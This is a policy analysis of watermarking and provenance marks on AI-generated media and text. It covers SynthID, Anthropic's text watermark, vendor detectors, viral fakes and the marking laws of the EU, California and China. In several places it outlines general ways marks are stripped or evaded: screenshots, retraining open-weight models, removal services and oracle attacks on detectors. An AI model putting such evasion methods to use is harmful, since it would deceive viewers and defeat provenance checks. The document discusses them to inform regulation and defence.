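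Marking seems to have spread since the 2025 survey, in which only five of the 50 tools wrote a manifest, including three of the ten that used their own model. In the September 2026 upload test, 11 of 17 files from ten popular tools had a confirmed manifest. The comparison is rough because the two groups of tools differ.

*AI Watermarking* (2026) names only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed imperceptible watermarks by September 2025. That list is incomplete, since the 2025 survey had already found one in Stability AI's DreamStudio. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted watermarks too, and marking laws took effect in August 2026. The 38% figure is best read as predating those laws.

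### Unmarked routes out of the same model

Many apps send the user's prompt to another company's model through an application programming interface (API) and get a picture back. If that company adds the manifest only in its own app, after the model has finished the picture, API customers receive a file without a manifest.

The Washington Post reported that in October 2025 the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the manifest that videos from the app carried. The 2025 survey found the same pattern among image tools. OpenAI and Stability AI marked pictures made in their own products, but apps built on their models did not automatically pass those marks on.

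OpenAI has closed much of the gap. Since May 2026 it has watermarked images from its API as well as from ChatGPT. The OpenAI video in the September 2026 upload test also came from a developer tool, and it had a manifest.

Open-weight models are harder to mark because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, so its maker can't add a mark on a server before the picture goes out. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models many small apps use, have published watermarking software for some of them. But a developer can leave that software out, on purpose or by oversight. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five popular models through Hugging Face's standard interface and found no mark in any of the pictures, even those from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev.

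They recommend building the watermark into the model itself, so that developers would have to remove it rather than add it. This would probably work well for ordinary apps, since most developers wouldn't bother to remove it. Nearly all the outside models named by the apps in the survey came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, so a change at those two companies would reach many apps. It would do much less against a determined forger, who could retrain the model to drop the watermark or keep using a copy downloaded before the change, whose output no later law or update can mark.

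### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023. By May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. PPC Land reports that the total a year earlier was a little over 10 billion items. *SynthID-Image* describes the watermark as covering all of Google's AI-generated imagery, but Google adds manifests in only "a growing number" of its tools.

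By May 2026, people had used the Gemini app to check for SynthID 50 million times, about once for every 2,000 images and videos Google had marked. Many of those checks must have been of pictures from other sources, so people have checked an even smaller share of Google's own output. This is one reason automatic checks by platforms matter much more than a tool viewers have to seek out.

The Gemini check has also been unreliable at times. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reports that the chatbot contradicted its earlier answer about the same video and seemed to mix up results within the conversation. Google first offered a separate SynthID Detector to journalists and other testers in 2025. It opened the tool fully on October 7, 2026, according to Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. A separate tool should avoid this mix-up because its answer doesn't depend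 on an earlier conversation.

OpenAI began adding manifests to its images in 2024. In May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark, which its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes as a backup for when the manifest is lost. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July, and in October it expanded its marking work to text in the European Union. It leaves visible watermarks to users, who it says can ask for one in the prompt, though few people planning to deceive others will do so.

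OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both the manifest and the watermark. If it finds neither, that doesn't rule out OpenAI's tools, since the marks may have been lost. An older OpenAI image may also return no result because it predates the company's watermarking. The tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs but not video. EBU (2026) reports that journalists have tried to get around this by checking screenshots from videos.

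Anthropic's models mostly produce text, and the company's text watermark differs from the kind that favors a secret half of the vocabulary. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

1. At each step, the model has a list of likely next words, such as "big" and "large".
2. Without a watermark, an ordinary random number decides between them. With one, the number comes from a secret key combined with the few words just before.
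3. Someone who has the key can later work out which words it would have picked, and see whether the text matches more often than luck would explain.

No word becomes more common overall, so Anthropic expects readers to notice no difference. Suppose a paragraph contains 20 places where two words were equally likely. All 20 word choices match the key if Claude wrote the paragraph. In someone else's paragraph, about ten would match by chance, and the probability that all 20 would match is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

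If an editor now rewrites ten of those places, about five of the ten still match by luck, for a total of 15. The chance that an unmarked paragraph has at least 15 matches is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 1 in 48

That is far too weak to justify accusing a student. Real edits can weaken the mark more than this, because changing one word also disrupts the check on the next few. Real word choices are also rarely this evenly balanced, so a detector needs a longer text.

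The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of words. The model has to write "4" after "2 + 2 =", much computer code has to be exact, and Claude adds few words of its own when it only corrects somebody's grammar. When Claude translates a person's essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though all the ideas are the author's. A match therefore shows that Claude probably processed the text, but not who came up with the ideas.

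Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered by its watermark, which now include several older ones. For six of those, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic applies the watermark inside the model, so it also covers text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe.

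Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for manifests in files, but the text detector is still in private preview. Those who can apply for access include regulators, police, news organizations, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some business customers. An ordinary reader can't use it to check a suspicious product review. But the restriction also hinders oracle attacks, in which an attacker uses a detector's results to work out how to remove or forge a mark.

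### A separate detector for each company

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organization, looked for public detectors from 13 companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated detector, although California's law had just begun to require one. The two organizations ran 243 tests on the detectors they found, and only one detector identified every image its own company's AI tool had made.

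This is a poor result for what should be the easiest case, because the same company runs both the generator and the detector. It can't blame a missing label on another company's version of a standard, as platforms can. Whether the generator failed to write a mark or the detector failed to read it, the person checking the picture gets no answer.

A company may mark its files without offering a public detector. Anyone can read a manifest with a general C2PA checker, but the public needs the owner's detector to read a watermark. In October 2025 OpenAI said it put an invisible watermark in Sora's videos, but it kept the detector for internal use. When eight platforms removed the manifest from The Washington Post's test video, viewers had no way to read any watermark that remained.

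Even good detectors are inconvenient when each covers only one company's products. The table combines information from the companies' own pages and from EBU.

| Detector | Whose content it recognizes | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checking tool | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's detector (preview) | Meta | Images, audio, video up to 50 MB |
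| TikTok's detector (preview) | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images up to 20 MB, video up to 100 MB |
| Anthropic's manifest checker | Anthropic | Files with Content Credentials |

Someone with a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's tool made it, so they may have to try several companies' detectors. A negative result from one detector is only weak evidence that the picture isn't AI-generated. Suppose a journalist receives 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 500 are AI-generated, and one company's tool made 200 of those. If that company's detector finds 90% of the 200, it flags 180. Of the 820 pictures without a match, 320 (39%) are AI-generated, compared with 50% of the original 1,000.

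A detector that covered several companies responsible for 400 of the 500 AI pictures would do better. At the same 90% rate, it would flag 360 of them and leave 640 pictures without a match, of which 140 (22%) would be AI-generated. The lack of a match still wouldn't be enough to call a picture real, but the journalist could run one check instead of several.

Google has begun sharing SynthID, its watermarking technology, with other companies. OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao, the voice generator ElevenLabs and the chipmaker NVIDIA have adopted it, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple as a partner. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public detector covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will soon cover Apple's. Google also sells businesses an AI-detection service that covers other popular models.

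Although Anthropic's text watermark is based on Google's published technique, it has its own key, so another company's detector can't read it. Meta's Content Seal is a different watermark altogether.

Because several large companies now share SynthID, an attack that defeats it threatens all their marks at once. Sharing it also gives Google considerable influence over what the public can check. These risks seem acceptable for now, because people can learn little from a watermark that only its maker can read. A company could depend less on SynthID by also adding manifests, as OpenAI does.

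### Watermarks found in viral fakes

Fact-checkers have found watermarks in several fakes that had already spread widely, including a hoax picture of Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Payne (2026) reports in *Fact Check* that the picture's SynthID watermark pointed to OpenAI's tools. The post he examined appeared on X on July 7, 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI announced that it was adopting SynthID, Google's watermark.

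Watermarks can also last for months. In May 2026 people shared a picture of an enormous crowd as if it showed a recent march in London. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* traced the picture back to at least February and found a SynthID watermark in it. Others had claimed that the crowd was at a Shakira concert in Brazil, so the watermark's evidence of AI use was as useful as the earlier date.

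Two cases from September 2026 are less clear evidence that marks survive. The first is a fake photograph of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found a watermark from Google's AI in the earliest versions, which leaves open whether later copies still had it. The second is a viral post that paired a real photograph of Melania Trump with a fake one of Caitlyn Jenner, in which Lead Stories found an OpenAI watermark. If the checkers took the fake photograph from the post, the mark survived being placed beside another picture.

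We can't calculate a survival rate from these cases because fact-checkers seldom report checks that find nothing. Snopes says that SynthID appears in practically all of its stories debunking fake images because it is convenient. When a detector finds nothing, a fact-checker has to use other evidence, such as a misshapen hand or an earlier copy, and has little reason to mention the detector. If the fact-checker finds no other evidence, there may be no story.

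To learn how often watermarks survive, readers would need a record of every check, including those that found nothing. Suppose 100 fakes go viral and a watermark is still readable in 30. Fact-checkers might publish 30 stories that mention a watermark, expose 50 other fakes by other means, and never settle the last 20. If the watermark had survived in only ten, readers would see fewer such stories, but each would still describe a success.

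EBU published one case in which Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI. The failure is relevant because people often photograph screens, but one picture can't establish how often the detector misses such photographs.

A watermark check could expose the McConnell hoax picture in minutes, but it could not prove that a real photograph was genuine. Five days after the hoax appeared on X, a genuine photograph of McConnell came out, and some people insisted that AI had made that one too. *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023* (McCullough, 2026) reports that forensic experts found no evidence that AI had made it.

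### Removal services

Services that remove Sora's visible watermark were online by October 2025, the month OpenAI released the app, according to The Washington Post. OpenAI also let customers on its "pro" plan download some videos without the visible watermark.

Removing a logo doesn't necessarily remove the invisible watermark, and many people who remove one may just want a cleaner picture. But EBU reports that some tools' makers claim they can remove SynthID, which isn't evidence that the tools work. Someone who uses one that fails may post a fake believing the watermark is gone, which would help fact-checkers.

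Neither The Washington Post nor the EBU reports how many people use these services. That number matters more than how quickly the services appeared, because a tool known only to a few hobbyists changes very little. But even a small number of users could matter if they make the most damaging fakes.

### Harmful fakes without a mark

The published fact-checks and platform audits don't show what share of known harmful fakes carried a mark. The closest figure is from August 2026, when platforms had labeled 14 of 43 deepfakes on sensitive subjects. But some of those labels may have come from the uploader or a classifier, and some of the unlabeled posts may have contained a watermark that the platform didn't read.

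A proper count would have to start with fakes that people had exposed without using a watermark, because otherwise the sample would contain too many marked pictures. Researchers would then find the earliest copy of each fake, run every available detector on it and publish which fakes the detectors missed.

The share is probably lower than for AI images in general, since a careful forger can avoid generators that add marks. But some forgers are less careful. The McConnell, Merz and Jenner fakes all came from two large companies' tools that mark their images, and the people who made the fakes either didn't know about the watermark or didn't manage to remove it from every copy.

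## Marking laws and their first results

China has required marks on AI content since September 2025, and the European Union and California have since August 2026. All three require AI companies to add the marks. They differ much more in what they require of social platforms, where audits have found that most marks disappear.

| Duty | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a mark | AI companies, since August 2, 2026 (December 2 for systems already on the market) | AI companies, since August 2, 2026; makers of new cameras and phones, from 2028 | AI companies, since September 1, 2025 |
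| Read marks | No direct duty on platforms | Large platforms, from January 1, 2027 | Platforms, since September 1, 2025 |
| Show an AI label | Professional users who publish deepfakes | Large platforms, from January 1, 2027 | AI companies, platforms and users |
| Keep marks in the file | No direct duty on platforms | Large platforms, from January 1, 2027, where feasible | Nobody may remove them maliciously |
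| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Set by other laws |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark their text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as AI-made. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and the European Commission allows companies to take cost and the state of the art into account.

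Deployers, who use these systems, must disclose deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake has to disclose it, but a man who posts one from his own account for fun does not, even if millions of people see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could exempt a large share of social media users.

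Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) notes that regulators have been able to enforce Article 50 since August 2. Article 99 of the act sets the maximum fine. But companies whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to mark their output, so the September 2026 upload test took place before many well-known generators had to comply. Even so, 15 of its 17 files had a machine-readable mark. Small apps may do worse, since in the 2025 survey they marked their images much less often than large companies did.

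Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, a deepfake must closely resemble a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appear authentic or truthful. A realistic depiction of a flood that never happened qualifies, but one of a dragon generally doesn't. Cropping and color correction don't count as manipulation, and the creator's intentions make no difference.

Of the 177 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues judged to be AI-generated or AI-manipulated, 102 didn't meet this definition. About a third of those 102 were digital graphics, such as infographics. The three researchers agreed only moderately on some of the criteria until they discussed their differences, so regulators and companies will probably disagree about borderline cases too.

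A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. By November 18, 2026, 103 organizations had signed its section on marking and detection, 219 had signed the section on labeling, and 266 had signed at least one, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section. Adobe, Midjourney, Runway and Stability AI were not on the list.

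The code's 103 signatories include companies that sell marking technology, as well as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, so not all of them make AI generators. Companies can legally decline to sign, but they then have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

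Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law for online platforms, directly requires platforms to preserve marks. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but platforms can choose others. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed a code of conduct on disinformation that commits them to detecting manipulative AI content and warning users about it.

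The DSA's suggestion concerns what viewers see, so a platform could follow it by reading a manifest, showing a label and then stripping the manifest. If a platform ignored marks altogether, the Commission would have to argue that the platform's measures against systemic risks were inadequate as a whole, which is much harder to prove than a missing manifest.

Europe also lacks official figures on labeling. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for AI labels. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media. About 9% of Instagram's decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those it removed the post or reduced its reach. The figures don't show how many posts Instagram labeled.

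### California's duties for AI companies

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. The act took effect on August 2, 2026, and the state amended it again on September 30 with two more laws, SB 1000 and AB 2713. It covers images, video and audio but not text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), requires an AI company to embed a mark that gives the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark can link to a permanent web page with these details, so a watermark needs to hold only a reference number. All of these requirements, including that the mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", apply only as far as is technically feasible, so a court would have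 to decide how much durability a company could reasonably have achieved.

The act first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the act now covers small generators if people in California can use them. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible mark.

Companies must still provide a free checking tool, but they can now direct users to someone else's, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). This change is sensible because several companies that share SynthID could send everyone to one detector, and those that had no detector in August can comply without building one. A company may also restrict access to prevent misuse, which should help against oracle attacks.

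Companies that license their models to others have a weaker duty. If a company knows that a licensee has changed a model so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. After notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it, and to report back. But the company doesn't have to check on its licensees, and if it doesn't, it is unlikely to learn of a violation that would require it to act.

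From January 2027, AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly offering any that don't add the required marks. The rule could greatly affect Hugging Face, where five popular models produced unmarked pictures in the 2025 survey, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

California law requires cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028 to embed marks by default, where this is feasible and widely adopted standards support it. Older devices are exempt, so unmarked photographs will remain common for years.

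### California's ban on stripping

The platform rules take effect on January 1, 2027. They cover social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must detect provenance data, show whether the data identifies content as AI-made or captured by a device, and let users inspect the data.

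The act also forbids a platform to "knowingly strip" this data or a digital signature, but only "to the extent technically feasible". The ban covers content that people upload, view or download. The 2025 version didn't mention downloads. Adding them matters because saved copies in the audits had usually lost their manifests.

The "knowingly" requirement is easier to meet in California's law than in American copyright law, where photographers also had to prove that a company knew the removal would help infringers. In California, it should be enough that the platform knew it was removing the data, which the big platforms could hardly deny after several published audits.

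The phrase "technically feasible" is more open to dispute. TikTok already writes its own C2PA record into the files of posts it labels. This is good evidence that other large platforms could do the same, even if one argues that it can't preserve a manifest while re-encoding millions of videos.

The act doesn't explicitly require the manifest to remain valid. If a platform compressed a picture and copied the old manifest into the new file, it would be hard to accuse the platform of stripping the manifest, even though verification software would reject it. A regulator could argue that the platform must also "reliably" show where content came from, but it's unclear from the wording whether the platform has to sign a new manifest.

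The act lets platforms ignore marks that neither comply nor work with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA manifests and the IPTC field would probably qualify. The SynthID watermark survives uploading far better than either, but might not qualify on its own. A watermark that leads to a stored C2PA manifest might qualify, because the act covers data "otherwise associated with" the content.

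Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, so they can delete a photographer's location as long as they keep the information about how the picture was made.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that stripped manifests throughout 2027 would owe

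365 × $5,000 = $1,825,000

That could ruin a small app but would mean little to Meta or Google. The total would be far higher if a court treated every stripped file as a violation, but the per-day wording makes this less likely. Sephora paid $1.2 million over allegations that included ignoring GPC, and penalties of that size have not made most websites comply.

### Challenges to state laws

Utah and Washington have passed similar laws, but federal courts could strike down any such state law. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down two other California laws on election deepfakes. The judge held that one, which required large platforms to block or label certain deepfakes, conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The judge held that the other, which restricted deceptive election content and required labels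 on parody, violated freedom of speech.

The AI Transparency Act is easier to defend because it applies to images regardless of their subject and requires platforms only to pass on factual information that came with the file. A platform could still argue that the state is compelling it to speak, or that Section 230 protects its decisions about how to display posts.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need the courts or Congress to block one.

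### China's chain of duties

China's rules are broader than the other two. Four government agencies issued them in March 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. AGORA provides a translation in *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

1. AI services must write embedded metadata into every file, giving the company's name or code and a reference number. They must also add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public.
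2. App stores must ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labeling materials.
3. Users must declare AI content when they post it.
4. Platforms must check each file's metadata. If it identifies the content as AI-made, they label the post as AI. If only the user says so, they label it as possibly AI. If neither does but the platform detects signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI.
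5. Platforms then write their own name or code, and a reference number, into the file's metadata.

Under the last step, the copy of a video that a platform serves should have a new mark even if compression removed the original. The European rules do not address this loss. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added new marks in the September upload test, perhaps because its owner, ByteDance, already has to do so in China.

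The rules encourage watermarks but require only metadata, which is the easiest mark to lose. Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that watermarks are more robust, but many small and medium-sized websites would struggle to handle them. To save money, the rules also require the metadata to record only the last platform that distributed the file. Platforms don't have to detect AI content that arrives unmarked, because they differ in their ability to recognize it.

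This was a reasonable compromise if the aim was to get thousands of companies to comply quickly. But the system depends on honest users, since anyone can remove the metadata with a screenshot and then declare nothing.

China also bans removal more broadly than California. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a mark, or provide tools for doing so. The rules don't define "maliciously", though the word presumably doesn't cover someone who takes a screenshot to share a joke. The rules set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

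### What the Chinese figures count

In February 2026, Yu reported that major AI services had labeled more than 150 billion items in the first four months and had supplied over a billion files containing marks. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. Based on these numbers, large companies seem to have adopted the system quickly, but the numbers don't measure how many marks survived. The 150 billion items include chatbot answers, most of which people never post, and one file may be posted many times or never.

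Yu also cited a survey of internet users taken a month after the rules began, in which 76.4% had noticed more labels and 60% considered them effective. A secretariat that works on China's cybersecurity standards ran the survey, so it wasn't independent.

The government has since announced several crackdowns. The figures below come from TechNode (2026), MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), Yicai Global (2026), and two AI-generated summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) and *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

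| Reported | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | 13,421 accounts penalized, over 543,000 items removed | Unlabeled AI content |
| March 21 | Over 37,000 videos removed, 3,400 accounts suspended and 600,000 videos labeled in about a month | AI videos, invented drama and staged marketing |
| May 2 | Over 98,000 accounts removed | Unlabeled AI content |
| May 12 | Over 520,000 videos removed and 68,000 accounts penalized since January | Short videos that were fake, misleading or hard to verify |
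| September 1 | Over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalized | Harmful AI content, including impersonation and violence |

The rows can't be added together, because they cover different offenses and may count the same accounts more than once. They also measure how active the authorities were, not how many people complied. A rise from 543,000 items to 5.6 million could mean more violations, a harsher campaign or a wider definition.

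The March row is the most informative about marking, since the six platforms added about 16 labels for every video they removed. Platforms can evidently label many old posts when a regulator insists. MLex reported that the CAC gave the platforms until the end of May to finish their labeling tools and until December to deal with unlabeled videos, including existing ones.

In April the CAC also announced action against three AI services, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI content properly, TechNode reported. CapCut and Dreamina belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, which had still not fully complied after seven months. According to China Daily, local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. A summons from a Chinese regulator may worry a company more than a $5,000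 fine.

### Independent checks in China

The best outside assessment is *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. In early June, nine months after the rules took effect, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. These spot checks show that unlabeled videos were easy to find, but they don't measure what share of AI videos lacked labels.

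Qian also reports that people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. If the 5.6 million posts in the September figure came from the four-month campaign that began at the end of April, the authorities dealt with about 46,000 a day, or one for every 2,800 videos uploaded. This isn't a violation rate, because most of those videos were presumably not AI-generated and some of the posts weren't videos. But it does show that campaigns can reach only a small part of what people post, so most enforcement has to come from platforms' routine checks.

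Platforms have their own reasons to be strict or lenient. In February, after realistic videos from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 caused an outcry, Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI posts that their creators hadn't labeled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Between January and April it handled over a million cases of AI misuse, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI. Qian thinks Xiaohongshu goes beyond what the state requires because automated accounts threaten the personal feel of its community. A platform that earns money from sheer traffic might prefer to tolerate them.

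Despite the ban on removal tools, sellers offer watermark removal on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and free programs are available on GitHub. AI companies also supply copies without the visible label. The rules allow this if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling the content, and the company keeps a record for six months. Dreamina charges for this option. The embedded metadata must stay in the file, but the buyer can easily remove it.

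People can avoid the rules by using a foreign generator. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0 produces videos without a visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN, a service that hides their location. The platform they post to must still check the file for a machine-readable mark, but may not find one.

Stricter checks have also hurt people who don't use AI. Writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms have wrongly flagged their posts, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it. Qian suggests that false accusations may push honest creators toward the evasion tools that forgers use. This is a problem with the "suspected AI" label in particular, because it is based on a platform's guess. A label based on metadata is much less likely to be wrong.

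China's technical standard specifies details such as the size of visible labels, but it sets no minimum share of AI content that platforms must catch. So neither the CAC nor an outsider can say whether a platform that misses half of this content has broken the rules. An upload test like those in Europe and America would at least measure how often platforms read marks that are still present in the uploaded files.

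The Chinese standard appears to be the source of the "AIGC" field that Kling AI and HappyHorse, both Chinese, wrote into their files in the September test. Western platforms showed little sign of reading the field, so a company can follow its own country's law and still produce marks that foreign platforms miss.

### India, South Korea and Vietnam

India's amended Information Technology Rules, in force since February 20, 2026, require labels on AI-made audio and visual content and, where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Services that generate such content may not let anyone remove the label or metadata. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is AI-made and use technical measures to check the answer.

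South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires AI businesses, but not people who post the content, to disclose AI-generated output. Violations carry fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images and video.

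## What enforcement would have to include

Marks can disappear at several points between the generator and the viewer, so a rule that addresses only one of them may achieve very little. The table lists a duty for each point, the companies it would have to cover, and a way to catch those that break it. California and China already require some of this by law.

| What goes wrong | Who would be bound | How a regulator could detect a breach |
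|---|---|---|
| The generator writes no mark | AI companies, app stores, sites that host models | Make pictures through the company's app, its API and other firms' apps, then check the files |
| The upload removes the mark | Platforms, content delivery networks | Upload marked files, save the copies and validate them |
| The platform can't read the mark | Platforms | Upload one picture several times, each time with a different kind of mark |
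| The label is missing or hidden | Platforms | View the post on an ordinary phone without opening any menus |
| Only the watermark's owner can read it | Companies that use watermarks | Submit files of known origin to the public detector |
| Someone sells mark removal | Sellers, app stores, shopping sites | Buy the service and test what it returns |

### Duties on generators and platforms

A marking duty has to cover every way a company supplies a model's output, because some companies have marked pictures made in their own apps but not those supplied through an API. App stores are a convenient place to check for marks, since a store could generate a few pictures with an image app before approving it. A dishonest developer could switch marking on for the review and off afterwards, so the store would have to repeat the test on the published app.

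Companies could also mark too much. If a phone labeled every photograph AI-edited because its software used AI to reduce noise, viewers would soon ignore the label. Young and colleagues advise lawmakers to require methods that are ready for use and to require more as the technology improves.

A law that requires platforms to preserve marks has to say what counts as preserving one, since an old manifest copied into a compressed picture is useless. A good rule would require the copy that viewers download to carry a valid mark with the same information about AI use. The platform could sign a new manifest that leaves out names and locations, but it would need to check the old manifest properly first, or it could be signing someone else's false statement.

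Content delivery networks resize pictures on their customers' behalf, so a network whose resizing removes a mark could fairly say that the publisher chose the settings. The law could require networks to offer a setting that preserves marks and to switch it on by default. A regulator could check this by requesting the same picture in several sizes and looking for the mark in each.

Some marks are lost for ordinary reasons. *Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 test by AI Identifiers in which only three of nine major platforms accepted C2PA-signed files automatically. The other six did not because of file-transfer limits, moderation procedures and old publishing systems that removed metadata. Engineers can fix problems like these, and a legal deadline would give their managers a reason to prioritize the work.

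A regulator could deal with unread marks by publishing a list of formats that platforms must recognize, including older C2PA versions and the IPTC field, and giving platforms six months to support each addition. The list should grow slowly because every extra watermark detector adds false alarms. Anyone can also write the AI value into an unsigned field in a genuine photograph of a politician and post it, hoping that the platform will label it as fake. Platforms should therefore word labels based only on unsigned fields more cautiously than labels based on trusted manifests.

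A display rule could require the label to appear beside the picture, visible without a tap. Young and colleagues also want platforms to let users download the complete manifest details or explore them in other tools, and they want C2PA to promote research-based display standards. Visible watermarks are a poor substitute. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people may take them at face value without checking the signed record, so a forged watermark could mislead them.

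### Detectors and removal services

One website could send a suspicious picture to every company's detector and show all the results together. The companies would not have to reveal their keys, and a journalist would not have to try each detector in turn. But a forger could use the same site to confirm that every mark was gone, so the site would need to limit queries, with higher limits for newsrooms. The rules should also forbid the operator and the companies from keeping uploads, because some people would submit sensitive pictures only to check them.

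American copyright law offers a possible model for regulating removal services. It bans the sale of tools that are primarily designed to break copy protection, are marketed for that purpose, or have little other commercial use. A similar rule could cover a website that advertises SynthID removal without covering every photo editor with a crop tool. It would need exceptions for researchers who test watermarks and for people who want to delete their location from a picture.

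Such a ban would have a modest effect. It could push paid services out of app stores and off shopping sites, which would deter people who want an easy option. It would do little about free software or sellers in other countries.

### A monthly audit

Legal force raised compliance with Global Privacy Control to just under half of the sites that researchers could check, so marking rules will probably need routine measurement as well. Publishing the results may also improve compliance. Most of the platforms in Indicator's October 2025 audit did better in March 2026, though it isn't known how much of the improvement was due to the bad publicity.

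Suppose that a regulator uploads 1,000 marked test files to a platform each month. The files come from many generators, and staff post them from ordinary accounts on different phones. A day later the staff check whether each post has a visible label, whether a saved copy still has a valid mark, and whether a viewer can open the record behind the label. The regulator then publishes the three shares. With invented results, a month might look like this:

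| Result | Files | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled | 620 | 62% | ±3.0 points |
| Mark kept in the saved copy | 350 | 35% | ±3.0 points |
| Record open to inspection | 200 | 20% | ±2.5 points |

If the files are a random sample and each succeeds or fails independently, the usual 95% margin for a share *p* of *n* files is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. For 1,000 files, that maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. Because both months' figures have sampling error, a change from one month to the next has to exceed about 4.4 points before it is clearly more than luck.

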